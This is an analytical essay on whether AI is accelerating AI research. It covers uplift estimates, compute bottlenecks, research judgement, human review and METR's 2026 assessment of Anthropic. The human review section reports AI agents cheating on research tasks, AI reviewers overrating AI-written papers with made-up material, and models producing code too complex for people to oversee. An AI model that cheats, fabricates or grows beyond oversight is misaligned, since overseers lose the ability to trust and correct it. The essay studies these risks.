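People do a task once, with AI or without it, so they have to guess how long the other way would have taken. The programmers in the first experiment could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. But they were wrong about the effect of AI on those times, even after many hours of using it. Some found work with AI less effortful, and people can easily mistake easier work for faster work.

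Even a correct estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week on core work that AI doesn't speed up, and the fifth day using AI to build a data display that would have taken nine days by hand. The same tasks would have taken 13 days without AI, so the researcher is 2.6 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the display and done a fifth day of core work. If the display is worth one and a half days of core work, AI makes the week's output only 1.1 times as valuable.

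Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long, so they were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's work. METR therefore recommends asking about value instead of speed, and preferably asking managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

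Research also speeds up by less than the researchers' uplift, because experiments need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' uplift to the power 0.55 and the growth in computing power to the power 0.45, then multiplies the two to get the overall speed-up. With no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.5 makes research 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 makes it 2.1 times as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace. If that statement and the formula are both roughly right, the poll's median was too high.

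### Does it matter whether a person and a tool are one mind?

Engelbart credited the amplified intelligence to the person and the tools together. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", arguing that a tool can be part of someone's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. For the notebook to count as part of his mind, he must always have it with him, be able to consult it easily and trust its contents without checking. Critics reply that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it.

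Many programmers always have a coding agent available, but those in METR's first experiment checked its suggestions and rejected most of them. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, which include trusting a tool without checking it, the agent was more like a colleague than like Otto's notebook. This may change as people stop reading the code their agents write, although it seems odd that checking less would extend a person's mind.

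Whether augmented humans count makes no difference to most versions of the threshold. The capability threshold requires AI to do all of AI research, so a researcher working with Claude doesn't meet it, even if the two are described as one mind. A speed threshold depends only on the pace of progress. The question does matter for the control threshold. If a few people ran the world with the help of extremely capable AI, anyone who counted the AI as part of those people's minds could say that humans were still in control. Everyone outside that group would have reason to worry about the elite Vinge described.

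The self-sustaining threshold depends on how fast uplift grows. In the research equation, uplift multiplies the number of researchers, L. A fixed uplift, even a fourfold one, speeds up research but leaves the growth exponent p unchanged. For acceleration to sustain itself, uplift must keep rising as AI improves. Suppose uplift is proportional to A^u, where A is the efficiency of AI software. Then:

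p = 1 + λu − β

This is above 1 when u exceeds β/λ, which equals 1/r. Under full automation u = 1, which gives the earlier condition that r must exceed 1. If r is 1.4, the central estimate for image recognition, u has to exceed 0.71. In that case, each tenfold gain in AI efficiency would have to raise uplift at least 5.2-fold.

In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. By these estimates, uplift rose about 1.5-fold in the first year and would rise 1.25-fold in the second. In this rough comparison, both rates are below the growth of about 1.9-fold a year needed to pass the threshold if AI efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates.

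Exaggeration matters less in this comparison, because it cancels out if people exaggerate by the same factor every year. A bigger problem is that METR recruited respondents mainly through GitHub, universities and its own contacts, so they may differ from researchers at the leading AI companies. Some of the rise also came from larger training runs, which would not keep growing with a fixed stock of chips. On this evidence, augmented researchers fall short of the self-sustaining threshold, but not by a safe margin, since the first year's rise would have been almost enough if r were 2.

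### Civilisation as a self-improving system

People and their tools have been improving each other for thousands of years. François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that this history counts against an intelligence explosion. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length.

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A clever person who grows up in the jungle, without a culture to learn from, achieves little, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He thought only civilisation as a whole, with its billions of brains, books and computers, could design an AI more intelligent than a person. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, but in his view its progress has been only linear, because every improvement runs into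 new bottlenecks. As knowledge grows, for instance, scientists have to train for longer and specialise more narrowly. He expected better artificial brains to be one more such improvement.

Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little about minds outside the human range from the careers of geniuses. Civilisation had also accumulated vast knowledge about Go, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge in three days without using any of it. This is a good answer to the claim that a single system can never outdo a civilisation. It is less convincing about science, where a system can't find out whether it is right by playing against itself.

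Yudkowsky also rejected Chollet's claim that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed up progress 50-fold, while computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up fivefold at most. Greenblatt's formula, extrapolated far beyond the range anyone has tested, gives 45-fold for the researchers and 22-fold for the computers, so Yudkowsky may have been about right for the researchers and too low for the computers.

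The claim of linear progress is the weakest part of Chollet's argument. Yudkowsky pointed out that world output has grown exponentially, and over the very long run it has grown even faster. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that for most of history, the larger the world's population was, the faster it grew. This fits a loop in which better technology feeds more people and more people invent better technology. It would also explain the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, so that higher output no longer led to more inventors. Civilisation did accelerate while its gains went into supporting more people, but each generation took about 25 years. AI could restore the loop, because a company can use its profits to buy chips and run more AI researchers.

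Chollet is right that a feedback loop isn't enough for an explosion. He also cites robots that help make better robots, and empires that use their armies to expand. These examples show that a loop can exist without causing an explosion, but they don't show how strong the loop in AI research is.

### An explosion made of many minds

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) also treats intelligence as collective, but concludes that explosions have happened before and that another has begun. All three authors work with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. In their account, each earlier explosion created a new social unit of thought. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe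 could run a system of grain accounts without knowing what it did for the wider economy.

They expect the next unit to consist of people and AI agents in changing combinations, which they call "centaurs". One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, and an agent with a hard problem may split into copies that divide the work. Intelligence would grow "like a city" instead of in a single mind.

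Their most interesting evidence comes from inside individual models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working, the text often resembles a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Nobody trained the models to do this, but the habit grew when developers rewarded them only for accurate answers. Experiments that strengthened the habit showed that it contributes to accuracy on hard problems. If debate between agents is useful too, a company might get more from agents with different roles than from identical copies. Less duplicated work would raise λ, and therefore the returns to research.

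A social explosion could therefore also be very fast, although Evans and colleagues present their view as an alternative to the "monolithic singularity". A million agents in one company's data centre would also be a society. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to Chollet, arguing that a hundred agents would have the same practical consequences as one if they pursued goals just as coherently. Evans and colleagues also say that humans will remain in the loop, but they don't explain why companies would keep them there once human involvement no longer improved the results, as happened in chess.

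"In a very real sense, the intelligence explosion is already here," they write. Their definition doesn't depend on the rate of progress. Writing changed human thought over thousands of years, and centaurs could be just as important even if AI research never becomes self-sustaining. The rate still matters for their main proposal, which is to govern AI agents through institutions like courts and markets, with defined roles and checks on power. Human societies took centuries to develop such institutions, and a fast explosion would leave little time to build new ones.

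## What limits self-improvement and what would show the limits relaxing

A million AI agents could propose experiments far faster than any data centre could run them or people could read the results. Besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas, four limits could slow the research loop: compute for experiments, research judgement, human review, and the physical constraints of hardware, energy and training time.

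### Experiment compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If automation multiplies the number of researchers while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has less computing for experiments. They might make up for this by thinking harder, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

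Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose research labour becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to computing. If a laboratory then uses about 20 per cent more labour per unit of computing, the elasticity is 2. If it uses 5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, the laboratory keeps the same mix of labour and computing whatever their prices, just as a car maker fits four wheels to each car however cheap wheels become.

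If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1 or higher, extra labour can raise research effort without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when only labour grows, assuming labour and computing start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
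|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case in the third row, where unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. A shortage of computing power could therefore stop progress from accelerating indefinitely but still let it become many times faster.

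Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and computing are good substitutes.

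They then counted experiments instead of raw computing. As models grow, a realistic test of a new idea has to grow too, and the cost of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values.

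Both answers come from the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess how much computing went into research, and they used a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research computing that year was nine times the computing used for final training runs, though the two estimates may not count the same things. A constant error would not affect the results, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

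The two versions differ over whether experiments must grow with the largest models. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments of a fixed size. If small experiments are enough, both inputs grow together, and acceleration could sustain itself even with an elasticity below 1. But if a useful experiment must always be a tenth as large as the biggest training run, it will always need a tenth of that run's chips, however efficient the software is.

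Chan and colleagues consider this question open. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might help them do it better. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most computing to find and validate. Gundlach's experiments with older network designs were consistent with this, since most of the measured gains grew with the size of the training run.

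In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns to research, r, that underlie Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up in 17 months. Their central values for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor is 1 and computing makes up two thirds of research spending, a fixed stock of chips cuts these values to a third, or about 0.4 to 0.6, and the acceleration dies out.

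Ho and Whitfill think that analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. They also propose testing how well methods from small training runs work in large ones, which is expensive because checking a method at the frontier takes a frontier training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers in such experiments. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. If twice the researchers would add almost nothing but doubling both would double progress, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is low.

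### How far thinking has replaced experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since measured the trade-off on a small scale in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate Claude model wrote and ran the code, so coding skill made little difference. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. A model that needs 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour result has a compute multiplier of 2, because its better choices help as much as doubling the chip's speed.

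The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that doubling took 14 months.

This is the best evidence so far that thinking can replace experiments, but it has two weaknesses. First, if we compare only final scores, ignoring computing, models' results relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are reaching an expert's result much sooner, but their final results are improving far more slowly. Second, the problems fit on a single chip and usually took under ten minutes to score, so they can't show whether the same skill works for ideas that need a very large training run.

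In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. It then needed about 28 per cent less computing to reach the same score, although the margin of error included no saving, and each attempt cost 53 per cent more. They also tested how well models predict the results of experiments, since an AI that can predict a result needn't use computing to find it. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030.

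Extra thinking is more worthwhile when experiments cost more. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign by AI agents that cost about $11,800, of which the agents' thinking made up 9 per cent. Doubling the thinking would have paid for itself if it had saved a tenth of the chip time. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), agents that planned before testing made 112 research attempts on six tasks, while a rival method with the same budget for thinking and writing made 158. The planning agents' results were comparable or better.

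Some of the savings come from removing waste, which a company can do only once. *ComputeWise* (2026) used a simulated chip to test eight leading models and found that 52 per cent of their chip time went into work needed for the answer. Eliminating all the waste would make the same chips at most 1.9 times as productive.

OpenAI is already moving chips from experiments to running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute running its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have started above 1 per cent, so the company can't repeat such a rise. The rise is also weak evidence about substitution between the two uses, because the coding models improved a lot over the same months and may just have become worth using.

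Randomly assigning teams different budgets of experiment compute and AI labour would give a clearer answer. The limit would be relaxing if teams with less experiment compute and more AI labour kept up with the others, and their methods then worked in frontier training runs. If companies multiplied their AI labour but algorithms improved faster only when experiment compute grew, the limit would still be holding.

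### Research judgement

More computing power doesn't help an agent that designs poor experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects on much faster chips and found that the agent was limited by its experiment designs. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

Researchers use judgement to choose a problem, design a way to investigate it and decide what the results mean. AI has improved much more at designing experiments for a given problem than at choosing between problems. Anthropic's test of the next step in a research session falls between the two. Its best model's score on that test rose from 51 to 64 per cent between November 2025 and April 2026.

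Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour, so a score above 50 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. When the researcher had made a strong move, the models won about 20 per cent of the time. If detours and strong moves were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the detour cases and 20 per cent of the others would win 42 per cent overall. It would reach 50 per cent only if researchers took detours in about two thirds of cases. The Claude model that judged the test also had to guess how the untried step would have gone. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either score, because Anthropic compared all the models on the same cases.

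Models do worse when they have to choose between whole projects. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that received clearly different scores from researchers who felt confident. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans.

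With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even a score of 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The human standard is also unreliable, since the researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions. The test therefore measures agreement with experts who have discussed a question, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked.

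Baig and colleagues found a possible reason for the low scores. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies only about four right out of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. On those 18, models may pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answers the question. If so, better instructions might fix part of the problem.

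Models also have trouble turning a promising direction into a plan. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that people in four fields went on to do. The proposals matched the human research much more closely in broad direction than in concrete approach. This comparison would count even a brilliant idea as a mismatch if nobody else had it. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst.

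Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts invented nothing new either. Most of their submissions, like the better AI ones, combined published methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new.

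Experts and models differed more clearly in how they interpreted results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. Models also depended on having a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but real research seldom comes with a reliable score.

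The Claude agents that closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers, did have such a score. Their computing cost about $22 per hour of work, far less than a researcher's time. But their results did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a reason to discount the 97 per cent, because a company gains from such research only if it works in the models the company uses.

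Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 per cent and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes at most 20 times as fast. Poor judgement therefore needn't prevent a large acceleration. But measuring direction by its share of the work leaves out the fact that a bad choice of direction can waste all the work that follows.

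To test whether the limit is relaxing, a model and a researcher could each make the same random sample of research decisions before anyone knew the outcomes. Better results at production scale from the model's choices than from the researcher's would be convincing evidence that it is. The limit remains if models keep improving on scored problems but stay near chance at choosing between proposals, and their discoveries still fail to transfer.

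### Human review

Suppose one engineer writes code for four days and a colleague needs one day to review it. If AI helps the engineer write eight times as much in those four days, the review takes eight days at the same reading speed. The colleague can read less carefully, let the queue grow, or hand some of the reading to another AI.

Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic tested this on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the engineers who wrote the code had missed. This is an improvement, but it is too small to offset the growth in the amount of code. If Anthropic produces eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, and Claude catches a third of the bugs that people miss, more than five times as many bugs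 get through as before.

Better code would reduce the need for review. A Claude model judged that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. About one session in four still didn't clearly succeed, and someone has to identify those sessions. Failures become harder to find as they become rarer, because people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right.

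Automated reviewers can share the weaknesses of the systems they check. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that two automated review methods gave agent-written papers more credit than human reviewers did. Some of those papers contained made-up material. An AI reviewer that overrates AI writing would miss the errors a laboratory most needs to catch.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work in a more promising way. An AI auditor read the full record of every attempt and flagged possible cheating, and people then checked only the flagged cases. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four of the leading models. Human work then grows with the number of suspected problems instead of the total volume of research, but nobody checks what the auditor misses. The rate of cheating was low partly because Jaffe and Sherburn had written the tasks and instructions to discourage it.

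Some future work may be beyond human review. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that models might write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, which would make it very hard to tell whether the models were acting as intended. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have already become harder to oversee.

Human review is becoming less of a limit if people spend less time on each accepted change and independent audits find no more serious errors than before. Faster approval alone is not enough evidence, because a company can always shorten the review queue by checking less. Review is still a limit if unreviewed work piles up, or if approval gets faster but later failures increase.

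### Hardware, energy and training time

A software intelligence explosion by definition runs on a fixed stock of chips, and chips already in use have electricity, so a power shortage wouldn't directly stop one. A shortage matters more for the kind of progress seen so far, which has depended on rapid growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

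Greenblatt's rough formula, which combines researchers' uplift with growth in computing, gives an estimate of how much a halt in computing growth would slow research. If experiment compute grows as fast as the whole chip stock, a year's growth makes research about 1.7 times as fast. To make up for losing that growth, AI would have to multiply researchers' uplift by a further 2.7 every year. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers reported a rise of only about 1.5-fold in a year. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments at 1, so if thinking is a poorer substitute than that, even a 2.7-fold rise would fall short.

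Anthropic names chip production, electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits, but considers a stall unlikely. It doesn't estimate how close any of these limits is. Building factories and power lines takes years, so companies can't respond quickly if AI suddenly makes more hardware worth buying. AI can help design chips, as AlphaEvolve does at Google, but a faster design doesn't help until a factory has made the chips.

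More capable AI could also relax the hardware limit by earning revenue that pays for more chips. Those chips make better AI, which brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although outside investors still fund much of their spending. The researchers expect this loop to be slower than the software loop. It would also be a different kind of explosion, because it depends on a growing stock of chips.

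Extra hardware does little to speed up steps that have to happen in order. A larger cluster can run more experiments at once, but a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next still has to wait. The longest wait is for training, which Chan and colleagues say takes three months or more for the largest runs. That sets the minimum time for each round of improvement that requires a new model. Developers can keep improving an existing model through post-training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same level with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

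If AI progress kept its pace through a year in which the chip stock grew much more slowly, the hardware limit would be relaxing. If progress slowed along with chip deliveries or grid connections, the limit would be holding. A sign that the training-time limit was relaxing would be a series of new models that each took less time to train but improved by as much as their predecessors did. Training runs that stayed at three months while every other step got faster would show that it was holding.

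### Limits that relax and limits that move

One step of a process can become much faster without speeding up the whole process much. Suppose a laboratory can write 100 changes to its training code each week, review 200 and test 250, so it completes 100. If AI lets the laboratory write 800, it still completes only 200, because review is now the slowest step. If an automated reviewer then raises review capacity to 1,000, the laboratory completes 250, the most its chips can test. Writing is now eight times as fast and review five times as fast, but the laboratory completes only 2.5 times as many changes.

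Output doubled once the limit on writing relaxed, and the bottleneck then moved to review and later to experiment compute. In a real example from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software during the first weeks of a computer security project called Glasswing. The slow part used to be finding vulnerabilities and is now patching them, and users remain exposed until the patching is done.

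The waste that *ComputeWise* measured may be another example. An agent that runs experiments without supervision saves a researcher's time, but if it wastes half its chip time, it replaces some of that labor with extra computing. This trade is worthwhile while chips are plentiful, but not when compute for experiments is the bottleneck. To tell whether it is worthwhile, a company would have to track the time, computing and human work needed to get from a research question to a confirmed improvement in a deployed model. Counts of lines of code or completed experiments cover only parts of that process.

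| Limit | Sign that it is relaxing | Sign that it is holding | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Teams with less computing and more AI labour keep up, and their methods work at frontier scale | More AI labour brings faster progress only when experiment compute grows too | Relaxing on one-chip problems; unknown at the frontier |
| Research judgement | AI's choices, made in advance on randomly sampled decisions, lead to better results than researchers' choices | Scores on set problems rise, but choices between proposals stay near chance | Relaxing for experiment design; holding for the choice of projects |
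| Human review | Less human time per accepted change, with no rise in serious errors | Growing queues, or faster approval followed by more failures | Under growing pressure as AI writes more code; AI reviewers help but miss a lot |
| Hardware and energy | Progress keeps its pace when growth in chips slows | Progress slows with deliveries of chips or power | Untested while the chip stock grows about 3.3-fold a year |
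| Length of training runs | Shorter runs with equally large gains per model | Runs stay at three months while other steps speed up | Holding for new models; post-training offers a partial way round |

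## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

Together, these limits have not stopped progress from speeding up at one leading company. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is the kind of figure needed to judge whether a speed threshold has been crossed. METR also guesses how much of the acceleration AI has caused. That question is harder, and most of the evidence on it is secret.

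### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that the data covered pre-training and reinforcement learning (post-training on scored attempts), and included forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

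Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and list what it had to leave out.

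Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Someone who saw all the evidence might still disagree with METR.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

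### How the capability index works

The estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to track progress over several years. No single test can do this, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later models score close to 100 per cent. Epoch's method combines many tests by giving each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, then adjusting all the numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on the same scale, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took.

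On a standard curve, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty gets half the questions right, and models one, two, three and four steps more capable score 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. Near the top, one step adds only three percentage points, so a few badly written questions can noticeably change a model's place on the index. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes its latest models the hardest to place.

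dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which must therefore have been about 15 points a year. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers noise in the scores under METR's preferred method. Other reasonable choices of method give anything from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration at all, to 2.9.

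When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress. METR still judges the ratio to be about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

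News reports dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured test scores on tasks with clear answers, and it is unsure how closely these scores track ability in messier work. As with any scale of intelligence, a gain of 29 points represents about twice as much research as a gain of 15 only if points near the top are as hard to gain as points lower down.

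### The search for a cause

Faster growth in training compute was the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, because a company that trains bigger models gets better ones even if its researchers learn nothing new. METR had Anthropic's figures for each kind of training and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

A rough calculation shows why METR could be so sure. Suppose larger training runs normally supply half of all progress and better methods supply the other half. For larger runs alone to double total progress, their contribution would have to triple. Training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year across the industry, would have to grow about 90-fold a year instead, and anyone with the company's records would notice that.

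Other causes are harder to exclude, because more staff, more experiment compute, better data or a new training method could all speed up progress without help from AI. METR thinks such factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders have little basis for assessing the judgement except METR's reputation.

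If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the bottom of METR's range, where the total acceleration is only 1.3, the same share gives a factor of 1.2. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also derives a factor of 1.7 from METR's results. Its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the probability of reaching that figure by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent.

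METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A new bottleneck could still appear, as human review did.

METR reports that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI is causing most of the acceleration, it must be doing so mainly by speeding up the work of the people who use it.

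### How much faster the researchers must be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling what researchers produce. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. If the runs keep growing at their old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. For overall progress to double in speed, methods must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the researchers' uplift has to be the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra allows for some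 uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, and estimates an uplift of between 4 and 9.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months at the new pace, the uplift needed may be about 10, meaning that a researcher would have to do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. That is worth far more than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12.

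The agreement between 10 and 12 gives only limited support to either figure. The figure of 10 comes from squaring the estimated pace, which magnifies any error in it. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the same steps give an uplift of only 2.1 to 2.6, before any allowance for lost easy ideas. The figure of 12 comes from people judging their own speed, which programmers in METR's first experiment got badly wrong. In April 2026, Redwood Research published a low-confidence estimate of 1.55 for Anthropic's staff. If that was right and 10 is right now, uplift rose more than sixfold in about half a year.

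### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's figures for code have risen far more than its capability index. Kwa reports that code merged per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. According to Infobae, Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, made before it went public, put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

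The gain in research speed is probably much smaller than the rise in code. Kwa estimates the uplift as the square root of the rise in code, or about 2.8 for an eightfold rise. Greenblatt's formula reduces that to a 1.8-fold increase in research speed. If better methods account for between half and two thirds of all progress, AI models improve only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The table applies these steps to each quarter.

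| Quarter | Code per person, against the old level | Researchers' uplift | Speed of research | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Second of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Third of 2026 | over 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.9–2.2 |

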